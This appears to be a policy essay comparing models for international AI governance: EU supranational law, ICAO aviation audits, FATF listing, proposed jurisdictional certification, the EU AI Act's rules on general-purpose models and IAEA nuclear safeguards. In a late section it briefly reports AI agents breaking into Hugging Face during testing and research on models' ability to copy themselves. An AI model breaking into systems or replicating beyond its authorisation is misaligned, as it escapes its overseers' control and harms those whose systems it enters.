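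The American government played a large part in bringing about the inspections. In the 1950s the United States was the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, and it would export only if buyers could show that the material stayed in civilian use. European companies needed the fuel, so they had to accept inspections to get it. The countries that dominate the supply of AI chips could make a similar demand if buyers had no other good source.

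Euratom's rules apply directly to companies, whereas the IAEA has to work through agreements with states. Governments have also been able to update Euratom's rules without renegotiating its treaty. The European Commission proposed new reporting rules in December 2023, and they took effect in July 2025 after the Council approved them, according to the Commission's *New Euratom Safeguards Regulation* (2025). Nineteen months is quick for international law, but several generations of AI models appeared in that time.

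### How an EU rule becomes binding

The EU can make rules only in areas where its member states have given it power by treaty. They have given it wide powers over trade and competition, for example, but national security remains their own responsibility. Every member must ratify a change to the treaties, so a state can be outvoted only in areas where all members have agreed to allow majority voting.

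Within those areas, most laws start with a proposal from the Commission, whose members must act independently of their home governments. Ministers in the Council can amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes only if they all agree, and the elected European Parliament usually has to approve the law too. A group of governments therefore can't easily write a law to hurt a member it dislikes.

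The ministers then vote. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, a qualified majority normally requires at least 55% of the states (15 of the present 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. States with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a proposal, but only if there are at least four of them, according to Lewik's *Qualified majority for acting in the Council of the European Union*.

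Suppose the Commission proposes a rule on factory emissions, and the three largest members, Germany, France and Italy, vote against it while everyone else votes in favour. Agence Europe's *Updating of EU Member States' population figures for calculating qualified majority voting* (2024) gives the official population figures for votes in 2025. The EU had 451 million people, of whom 18.49% lived in Germany, about 15% in France and about 13% in Italy. These shares change little from year to year.

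| | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| States | 24 (89%) | 3 (11%) |
| Population | about 53% | about 47% |

If Germany, France and Italy oppose a proposal that the other 24 EU states support, it passes because three states are too few to block it. The 24 have some 240 million people, far fewer than the 293 million that the population test requires, yet the three must obey the rule even though their governments represent almost half of the EU's people. If Malta, with about 0.1% of the population, joins the three, the proposal fails. Malta could abstain rather than vote no, since an abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

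Small states can also block a rule if 13 of them refuse it, because only 14 states then remain in favour, one short of the minimum. The 13 smallest members have roughly a tenth of the EU's population. The formula thus prevents either a large group of small states or a few large ones from imposing a rule on the rest. In practice, ministers usually negotiate until nearly everyone can accept a text, but they know that a vote is possible.

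Once adopted, a European rule gets much of its force from two court judgments of the 1960s. In 1960 a Dutch transport company, Van Gend en Loos, complained that customs officers had charged it 8% duty on a chemical from West Germany when the rate should have been 3%. The European court held in 1963 that the company could rely on the treaty in a Dutch court even though no Dutch law gave it that right, a principle called direct effect. A year later, in a case about an Italian electricity bill, the court ruled that European law prevails over conflicting national law, a principle called primacy.

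The treaty stated neither principle explicitly, and several governments had argued against direct effect in court, but national judges largely accepted both. When they are unsure what EU law requires, they ask the Court of Justice for a ruling and apply it in their own judgments. A government that wants to ignore an EU rule may therefore have to defy its own courts, which is far harder in a democracy than ignoring a foreign tribunal.

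Some of the highest national courts claim final authority over whether EU law applies in their countries. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a European ruling on bond purchases by the European Central Bank, and in 2021 Poland's constitutional tribunal rejected parts of the EU treaties. Such conflicts are rare, but they show that the primacy of EU law depends on national judges continuing to accept it.

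If a government breaks EU law, the Commission first writes to it and asks for an explanation. It can then set out its legal case formally, and if the government still refuses to comply, sue it. Most disputes end before they reach court. A government that loses must obey the judgment, and if it does not, the Commission can ask the court to make it pay a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. While a case is running, the court can also order a government to stop what it is doing and fine it for every day it continues.

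### What happens when a government refuses

In July 1965 French ministers stopped attending Council meetings. President Charles de Gaulle objected to a Commission plan that would have given the Community its own revenue and its parliament more say over spending. He also wanted to prevent the wider use of majority voting that the treaty required from January 1966. This "empty chair" crisis lasted about seven months, and the other five governments neither expelled France nor took it to court.

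France returned to Council meetings after the Luxembourg Compromise of January 1966. All six governments agreed that when a decision touched a country's very important interests, they would try to find a solution that everyone could accept. France held that they must then keep negotiating until all agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement. The compromise had no legal force, yet governments mostly avoided outvoting each other until the 1980s. A treaty that allows majority voting may therefore change little if a powerful member threatens to walk out.

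But de Gaulle had strong reasons to end France's boycott of the meetings. France did not want to lose the common market, and its farmers wanted the common farm policy. Many farmers were angry about the boycott before the presidential election of December 1965, in which de Gaulle failed to win outright in the first round.

In October 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary body for judges, which the court considered a threat to judicial independence. The government refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. The court halved the rate in April 2023, after Poland had made some changes, and the penalty ended that June, totaling more than €500 million.

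Over a year, a fine of €1 million a day comes to only about 0.05% of Poland's economic output. The Commission had more leverage from the tens of billions of euros in grants and loans it was withholding over the same dispute. It released them in early 2024, after a new government had taken office and promised to restore the courts' independence. Polish voters had removed the old government for many reasons, so it's hard to say how much the withheld money contributed.

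Hungary kept its disputed rules despite a larger penalty. In June 2024 the court ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, because it had not complied with a 2020 ruling on the treatment of asylum seekers. Viktor Orbán's government also refused to pay, and the Commission again deducted the money. The rules were still in force a year later, which shows that a government can accept a fine to keep a policy it values enough.

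The other members cannot expel a state that behaves like this. They can suspend its voting rights, but only if all of them agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's basic values. For years, Poland and Hungary protected each other from such a decision. The EU can still collect fines without the offender's help by deducting them from its EU payments, which every member receives. An AI agency would make no such payments to the United States or China, so it could apply similar pressure only if it controlled something else they wanted.

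The Coal and Steel Community's treaty was to last 50 years and had no provision for leaving early. EU members can leave under Article 50 of the EU treaty, which took effect in 2009. A departing government gives notice and has two years to negotiate terms. The remaining members can extend this period only if they all agree. EU law continues to bind the state until it leaves.

Britain voted to leave by 52% to 48% in June 2016, gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020. It followed most EU rules until the end of that year, four and a half years after the referendum. It also left Euratom, so it had to set up a national system of nuclear inspections. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, assumes that Brexit will eventually leave productivity 4% lower than it would otherwise have been. That figure is uncertain, partly because the pandemic arrived as Britain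 was leaving, but most economists agree that Brexit has an economic cost.

Brexit suggests that a supranational body can bind its members tightly and still let them leave. The EU could tolerate Britain's departure because most of the damage fell on Britain and no one's security was threatened. With frontier AI, a state might leave in order to gain a lead before the others could respond, a move known as breakout. Much of the harm would then fall on the remaining members. A two-year notice period would help only if the departing state kept admitting inspectors and obeying the rules during it, and a government planning a breakout would have little reason to do either.

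### Why did the states agree?

Scholars disagree about why European governments accepted these constraints. Their explanations matter because an AI agency would have to include military rivals that share neither a common market nor a court.

The American political scientist Ernst Haas gave the classic account of integration as a gradual process in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). He argued that cooperation in one area creates pressure to cooperate in others, an effect he called spillover. For example, a common market in coal doesn't work well if railways charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal, so the six governments also had to regulate freight rates. Companies and trade unions then began to lobby the new European officials as well as their own governments, and some groups that had opposed the Community came to support it.

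The steps from coal and steel to a general common market fit this account fairly well, but the defence vote and the empty chair do not. Haas later conceded that he had underestimated nationalism and that his theory had become outdated. If he was right about the early years, an AI agency should start with a narrow technical task, such as collecting reports of accidents, and let the people who find it useful ask for more. But spillover takes decades, and it depends on companies and other groups that can work across borders to press their governments. American developers can lobby Washington, but Chinese developers have much less freedom to campaign for their own state to come under international control.

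Andrew Moravcsik, another American political scientist, thought that national governments had controlled European integration throughout. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998) he examined five major bargains struck between the 1950s and the 1990s. He concluded that governments mostly pursued the interests of their own producers, and that those with the least need of a deal got the best terms. In his view, governments gave power to common institutions because they did not trust one another to keep the bargain.

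Suppose Germany promises to open its market to French wheat, and France promises to open its market to German cars. Each government will later be tempted to protect its own farmers or carmakers with a new inspection rule or hidden subsidy. If each expects the other to cheat, neither will open its market. The European Commission investigates complaints and the EU's court can strike down the rule, so the promises become what political scientists call credible commitments, and both countries can gain from the trade.

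Robert Lieshout, Mathieu Segers and Anna van der Vleuten (2004) checked Moravcsik's sources on de Gaulle and argued that they did not support his claim that de Gaulle cared more about wheat than about French power. Moravcsik's theory also explains the big treaties better than the years between them, when judges established direct effect and primacy without a new bargain.

Moravcsik's argument gives some hope for AI because it applies even to rivals who don't like or trust each other. The United States and China might both be safer if neither built certain systems, but each would fear that the other was cheating, so both have a reason to want a strong monitor. However, if one violation could produce a decisive lead in AI, a slow court judgment would be useless. When a European government cheated on trade, by contrast, its neighbours usually lost some sales, and the court could stop the cheating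 a few years later. Verification would have to catch AI violations early, and the other states would need a way to respond without a court.

The British economic historian Alan Milward argued in *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992) that voters after the war expected jobs, welfare and decent farm incomes, and that governments pooled sovereignty where they could not deliver these alone. Belgium, for instance, had expensive, outdated coal mines. The Coal and Steel Community helped to subsidise them, largely with levies on German producers, which gave Belgian miners more time to adjust. On this view, nation-states became stronger by giving up some legal independence.

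A government might accept an AI agency for the same reason if it could no longer protect its citizens from AI attacks launched abroad. This applies most clearly to countries without leading AI developers, because they have little control over the technology to give up. The United States and China would give up more, and they may expect to protect their citizens better by staying ahead. If Milward's account is right, the states most eager to join will therefore be those with the least AI development to restrain.

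A fourth explanation is American power. The United States gave Western Europe economic aid, encouraged its governments to cooperate and, through NATO, promised to defend them. France could let German industry recover because American troops protected France from any renewed German threat. In October 1954, two months after the Defence Community failed, the French government agreed to German rearmament within NATO, and Britain promised to keep forces on the continent. Western European states could then argue about coal and wheat without fearing that a neighbour would use its economic gains to invade them.

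American protection cannot be the full explanation, because Japan and South Korea also had it and built no common court or executive. American pressure also failed to save the Defence Community, and may have contributed to its defeat. But the guarantee probably made the economic bargains much safer to accept. Of the four explanations, this is the least encouraging for an AI agency, because no stronger power can promise to protect the United States and China from each other. Their nuclear weapons may give each country some of the same reassurance, but only as long as neither believes that the other's AI could disable its weapons.

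## Can market access make states and developers follow common rules?

The European Union binds its members through a shared court and a common budget, and an AI agency would probably have neither. Civil aviation also lacks them, and no world regulator can ground an unsafe airline. Airlines almost everywhere still follow much the same safety rules, because other governments can refuse to let them in. Under some proposals for AI, the same pressure would lead states to adopt common rules without being forced, because their companies couldn't sell abroad otherwise.

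### Standards, audits and closed airports

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for everything from pilot licences to runway lights. Its 36-member Council adopts each standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states object. But a state that doesn't apply a standard only has to notify ICAO of the difference, which then appears in a published supplement, as SKYbrary's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* explains. ICAO calls the implementation of its standards a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of national authorities.

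However, states that opt out of ICAO's standards can have their planes turned away by other states. Under the Chicago Convention, states have to accept each other's pilot licences and aircraft certificates only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that China wrote this condition into its own aviation law.

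Governments therefore need to know which countries supervise their airlines properly, and ICAO has audited its members since 1999 to find out. Its auditors work through a long list of standard questions, such as whether a country trains its inspectors, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it passes. In 2023, for example, Nigeria failed 53 questions about airports and scored about 57% in that area. By April 2026 its preliminary airport score was 95%, which implies that about six failures remained. Its overall score rose from 70% to 91%, according to African Pilot (2026).

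Most countries do less well. ICAO put the worldwide average at 69% in 2025. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* shows that in the audits of 2022 to 2024, countries scored lowest (57%) on fixing safety problems they already knew about, and nearly as badly on inspections and qualified staff. Countries evidently have more trouble finding people to apply aviation laws than passing them. An AI agency could expect the same problem, since engineers who can test frontier models are scarcer than aircraft inspectors and developers pay them far more than governments do.

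The audits are also infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audits and similar checks in 2025, along with seven postponements. At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to check every member once. It identified 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985. The new deputy director in charge of the programme sees a need to explore time limits for old results. Some of these results presumably describe authorities that have since changed a lot.

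ICAO can do little when a state scores badly on an audit. It can publish the score and arrange help, as it did for Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit, when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people on site. But it can't close a country's airspace or shut down its routes, according to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021). The Chicago Convention lets the ICAO Assembly suspend the vote of a state that defies a ruling in a formal dispute, but that power doesn't cover low audit scores.

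National authorities impose the penalty for failing to meet International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other countries supervise their airlines to these standards. It rates each country's authority, not individual airlines, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. It places countries in Category 1 if they meet the standards and Category 2 if they don't. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US routes, but they can't add new ones or code-share with American airlines. In April 2025 Bangladesh and the joint authority of six small Caribbean states were in Category 2, according to the list in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

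### Thailand's ten years in Category 2

ICAO audited Thailand in early 2015 and raised a serious safety concern. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines. That December, the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 because its aviation authority had too few technical officers and had problems certifying airlines to carry hazardous goods (Shepardson, 2025, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*).

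Thailand had resolved ICAO's concern by 2017 but did not regain its American rating until April 2025. CAPA, an aviation research firm, reports that the FAA began a new assessment in November 2024 and found 36 problems to correct. The Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand says that it revised its regulations and that the FAA agreed, after a final visit in March 2025, that all the problems had been corrected.

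Thailand took about two years to satisfy ICAO and nearly ten to satisfy the FAA. The pandemic probably explains some of the delay, but closing a market also puts little pressure on a country that wasn't using it much. Thai Airways had stopped flying to the United States a few weeks before the FAA's downgrade, so it mostly lost future routes and code-shares. Flights to Japan and South Korea, by contrast, were a large part of Thai airlines' business.

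United Airlines resumed flights to Bangkok in October 2025, and CAAT (2025) presented this as a result of the better rating. But United had left more than 11 years earlier, before the downgrade, and the rating never stopped American airlines from flying their own planes to Thailand. The better rating may still have influenced United's decision to return.

The EU publishes a list of airlines that it bans from its airports or allows only under restrictions. The European Commission draws up the list with advice from national experts, and every member state must apply it. The Commission can ban a single airline or all those licensed by a country's authority. In mid-2025 the list named about 170 airlines, most of them because their home authorities supervised them badly. In 2007 the EU banned every Indonesian airline, and it did not clear the last of them until 2018. Yet in December 2015, the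 month of the American downgrade, the EU reviewed Thailand and banned none of its airlines. Regulators applying a common standard can therefore reach different judgments, which gives a state with a poor record some room to use its access to one market to resist pressure from another.

Flying has become very safe under this system. ICAO counted 85 accidents on 38 million commercial flights in 2025, four of them fatal. Accidents were down from the year before, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training must account for much of that, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, as the audits they demand of their alliance partners suggest. Enforcement without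 a world regulator is therefore compatible with a very good safety record, though these figures don't show how much of the record is due to it.

### Does a bad listing change what governments do?

International finance has a similar system with even less law behind it, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has no treaty. Its members, about 40 governments and regional bodies, agree on 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and review whether countries follow them. The FATF's "grey list" is for countries that have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them. Its "black list" is for a handful of the worst cases, and it asks members to take countermeasures against them. It does not call for sanctions against grey-listed countries, but foreign banks tend to ask more questions about payments from those countries or stop handling the payments.

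There is fairly good evidence that gray-listing hurts countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that money flowing into a country fell by an average of 7.6% of its annual output after a listing. Listed countries often have other troubles that put off investors, and the estimate can't fully separate the effect of those troubles from the effect of the listing.

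Governments also respond to being listed. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries, and she traced much of this to pressure from banks and investors. South Africa rushed a long package of amendments through parliament in late 2022 to avoid a listing, but was put on the grey list anyway in February 2023. It came off in October 2025 after completing 22 agreed actions, which went beyond changing laws to include more investigations and prosecutions.

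FATF's overall record is harder to judge. Trager and colleagues cite its finding that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But they concede that nobody can measure trends in money laundering well, so it's uncertain how much crime the new laws prevented. FATF warned in 2022 that many countries with adequate laws still made poor use of them. An AI agency that counted laws and licensing offices could likewise report high compliance even if developers had changed little about what they do.

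The United States, the most powerful country in finance, has also stayed off the grey list. In 2016 FATF gave it the lowest possible mark for transparency about who really owns companies. The country's other results were good enough that it did not meet the criteria for listing, so its absence isn't proof of favouritism. Still, it's hard to imagine banks treating the United States as they treated South Africa, because they can't do without dollars.

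### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a system for civilian AI that borrows from ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization. Under this system, which they call jurisdictional certification, an international body would certify countries' regulation of AI, and other countries would restrict trade with those that lacked a certificate. The proposal leaves out military AI, which they expect will be harder to govern and take longer.

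Participating states would first agree on minimum standards. One version would require each country to license the training of models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The thresholds could be, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP for a model and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. A licensed data centre could not rent its machines to an unlicensed developer, so a developer avoiding the regulator would struggle to find enough compute.

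A new International AI Organization would then audit each country to check that it had written the standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would normally deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors wouldn't learn how the companies' models work. This makes the plan easier to accept for a country with leading developers. A country without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies. A country that passed the audit would get a certificate, which it could lose if its enforcement weakened.

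Certified states would ban imports of AI products from uncertified states, and of other goods that depended on such AI. For example, a carmaker that designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified state could not sell the car in any state that enforced the ban. States could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified states.

Trager and colleagues would also require a country to impose these trade restrictions itself in order to get or keep its own certificate. This strengthens the system because governments are usually reluctant to punish a trading partner and would each like the others to bear the cost. A government that quietly kept buying from an uncertified country would risk its own access to every other market. But if one or two large economies left, the remaining members might find the restrictions too expensive and drop them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such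 a departure could set off a cascade.

Supporters of using market access to enforce common rules cite *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022), which found that agreements on trade and finance generally worked, unlike most of the treaties it studied. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a treaty that lowers tariffs gives each member something it wants, whereas a safety treaty with trade penalties requires members to accept a burden. The proposal gets stronger support from the study's finding that enforcement mechanisms could make other kinds of treaty more effective, and from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries outside it.

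Enforcement at the border would be much harder than in aviation. Airport staff can see which airline has landed, but a customs officer can't tell which AI model was used to design a set of brakes. Importers would have to keep records of the AI they and their suppliers used, and someone would have to audit those records. People can also download model weights from abroad. The import ban would probably work best against large companies that sell AI services openly, and worst against small firms running a free model on their own computers.

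Trade law is a smaller obstacle. A government that restricted imports might have to show the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the restriction had an important aim, helped achieve it and was no stricter than necessary. Trager and colleagues think most of these restrictions would pass if they followed an agreed international standard and reduced the danger. In any case, the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that lost could block the ruling by appealing.

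### When the country that fails is a leader

Thailand and South Africa depended on foreign markets more than those markets depended on them. The same might not be true with AI, because the uncertified country could be the United States or China, where most of the best developers are, or a country that supplies the chips.

In one aviation case, importers acted against the leading country, the United States. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and other authorities had largely relied on its judgment. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the United States gave in the day after that. European regulators then did their own review before letting the plane fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA had cleared it. Importers took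 these steps against one of America's largest exporters without a vote at ICAO.

The regulators that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX had some advantages that governments might lack with AI. They were responding to two highly visible crashes that seemed to have a similar cause. Airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime, and Boeing had a European rival, Airbus. A government that shut out the best AI models might find that its companies fell behind competitors abroad, and it would have to act before a disaster, based on test results or expert warnings.

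A ban gives a developer a financial reason to comply only if the profit it would lose exceeds the cost of meeting the standard. Suppose a developer in an uncertified country earns 40% of its profit in certified ones, and meeting the standard would cost it 10% of its total profit. If all the certified countries close their markets, it loses far more by staying out, and it will press its own government to join. If the countries that close their markets provide only 5% of its profit, it is better off staying out. Each certified country will be tempted to keep its own market open while the others enforce the ban, especially if the developer's model is very good. Requiring members to enforce the ban to stay certified is meant to remove this temptation, but it works only if they expel members that cheat.

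There is some evidence that leading AI developers care about access to a single market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company shut off ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information about their data and adding an age check. These changes were easy to make, though. When Meta faced uncertainty about European rules in 2024, it kept its new image-processing models out of the EU. Nobody has yet tested whether a developer would delay or weaken its best model to keep foreign customers.

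If the United States were uncertified, other countries could in theory withhold advanced chips and the machines used to make them. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that American firms design, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. But ASML's machines contain American technology, and Washington has already used that, along with diplomatic pressure, to limit their sale to China. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons. The United States would therefore have more leverage over the Netherlands and Taiwan in a dispute over certification than they would have over it.

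Threatening to withhold advanced AI chips would not persuade China to follow common rules, because the United States has already restricted their export to China since October 2022, and China has responded by building up its own chip industry. Members could instead offer to lift the restrictions in return for certification, but the United States imposed them mainly to hold back China's military, and a certificate for civilian AI would not remove that reason. Some Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so buyers abroad can use the models without importing anything from the developers.

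Market access would therefore work best on countries in the middle, which build or use a good deal of AI but depend on others for chips, models or customers. Bringing them in would still be useful, since developers would have fewer places to escape their regulators. But market access can't make the two leading countries accept the rules if both would rather stay outside. If one joined, market access would mostly add to the pressure on the other.

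One possible way round this is a smaller club. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for democracies to coordinate regulation, share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. Amodei also wants governments to be able to keep a frontier model off the market if it fails independent tests, as they would an aircraft. Ryan objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would also threaten people outside the club, and that members couldn't check what happened in the countries they had shut out. Trager and colleagues accept that a club would have less legitimacy, but they expect it to be quicker to set up and its members to share information more readily. They suggest it could admit others later. ICAO's experience partly supports Ryan. The FAA can judge a foreign authority because that authority opens its files to get a better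 rating, and a country with no prospect of admission would have no reason to do so.

### The AI Act as a regulator already at work

The EU already uses market access to regulate AI. Its AI Act of 2024 binds any developer that offers its models in the EU, even one whose staff and computers are all in California. Only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. For these models, the EU has a supranational regulator that deals directly with companies, as Euratom does for nuclear material.

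The EU AI Act regulates most AI by what people use it for (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*). Software that sorts job applications, for example, faces stricter rules than software that recommends films. General-purpose models don't fit this scheme, because their developers can't know every use in advance. The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

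Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the presumption to apply. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴, which is too few.

The two models might be equally dangerous, and Bello objects that the threshold measures computing power rather than what a model can do. It will also catch fewer dangerous models as developers learn to get more from the same compute. The Act allows for this to some extent. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not risky. But a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, while tests can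 give conflicting results. Bello cites two groups of Chinese researchers who tested the same models for the ability to copy themselves and reached opposite conclusions.

Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built the models, give information to companies that build products on them, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of freely available open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks found, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

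A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance another way and can expect more questions.

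Signatories keep a good deal of freedom because, as Bello notes, the code asks for risk levels based on what a model can do but lets each company set its own. The danger is that a company will change a level once its model reaches it. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met the literal wording of its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but said the model didn't pose the risk the threshold was meant to catch. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may well have been right about the model, but a company that was wrong could also have rewritten its threshold. The AI Office can object to such changes, and whether the code restrains companies will depend largely on how often it does.

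The rules took effect in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice and guidelines on which models the rules cover |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for new models; the Commission and the member states endorse the code |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply |

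Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and test a model, either through the developer's software interface or by examining the source code. It can bring in outside experts for this. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

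This is more power over companies than ICAO or FATF has ever had. But by December 2026 the Commission had held it for only four months, which is little time for a case to go from a first document request to a decision and a court appeal. Signatures on the code are better evidence so far. Most of the leading American developers agreed to a foreign regulator's rules a year before the Commission could fine them, presumably because they wanted to keep selling to 450 million people. But some had already made similar promises voluntarily, so the code may have changed their conduct less than the list of signatories suggests.

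### Models that never go on sale

The Act depends on a developer putting a model on the EU market, but the most capable models may spend months inside the company first, or never leave it. Bello's main complaint is that outsiders can't see these models. She cites a warning by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors that when companies build systems that automate AI research, they will use them internally first. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, so the public learned about the model's abilities from its results.

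The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble adds that the rules should not cover a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only helps engineers in San Francisco design the next model could plausibly stay outside the law. It could still do harm in Europe, for instance if someone stole it or it broke into computers there. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was testing them. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

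The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly address this problem. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and apply the duties on systemic risk throughout, so a developer that intends to sell a model in the EU can't ignore the dangers until release. Defenders of the Act can add that the exemption for internal use is narrow, because it may not cover a company that relies on an internal model to run a service for European customers. Lawyers will probably argue about how essential the model must be to the service before the exemption is lost. But neither point covers a developer that keeps its best model to itself and sells Europeans a weaker one.

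Other governments haven't closed this gap either. Bello reports that in 2025 the United States revoked an order that required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of compute. China's 2023 draft rules covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them.

A regulator could use market access to learn about models that a company doesn't sell. The EU, for example, could let a company sell frontier models only if it also disclosed any more capable ones it used internally. Similarly, the FAA examines a country's whole system of aviation supervision before it lets one of that country's airlines add a route. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to impose such a condition, and American developers would complain that it was regulating laboratories in California. The AI Office would also have to check that disclosures were complete. It can test declared models,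 but to find an undeclared one it would need evidence from the data centres, chips or staff the company used, most of which are outside the EU.

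## Could inspectors check AI developers as they check nuclear material?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is good at checking the uranium and plutonium that governments declare, but for decades it has been much less reliable at finding material they hide. The EU's AI Office has the same difficulty with undeclared models.

### The bargain behind nuclear inspections

Most countries accept IAEA inspections because they have joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to build nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. In return, these countries may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five nuclear-weapon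 states promise to negotiate on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

The five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their facilities the IAEA may inspect, and they can later withdraw material from inspection, as Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* explains. This kind of inequality is common. *Who watches the watchers*, an analysis of 128 arms-control agreements, finds that agreements with stronger monitoring put heavier burdens on those monitored without giving them matching power to contest the results. Its author fears that an "IAEA for AI" would leave poorer countries in the same position.

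An AI agency with the NPT's exemptions would also miss its main targets, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which are both exempt from full nuclear inspection. To cover them, the agency would have to inspect the strongest states' most valuable technology, which the IAEA has never had to do.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA calls its accounting and inspections "safeguards". A government first declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and describes the plants that handle it. Each plant keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and the government passes them to the IAEA. (Euratom's inspectors get theirs directly from the companies.)

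Inspectors then check whether the figures add up:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 70 kg. It should have 180 kg left. If inspectors measure 179 kg, the missing kilogram may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. If they measure 165 kg, the missing 15 kg is a serious problem.

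The IAEA judges how serious a shortfall is by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched when that share reaches 20%.

Accounting alone isn't enough at a big plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could hide 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. So inspectors also seal containers and put cameras in storage halls to check whether anyone has moved material since their last visit.

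Nuclear inspectors visit often enough to catch a diversion before the material becomes a weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. It allows more time for material that needs more processing.

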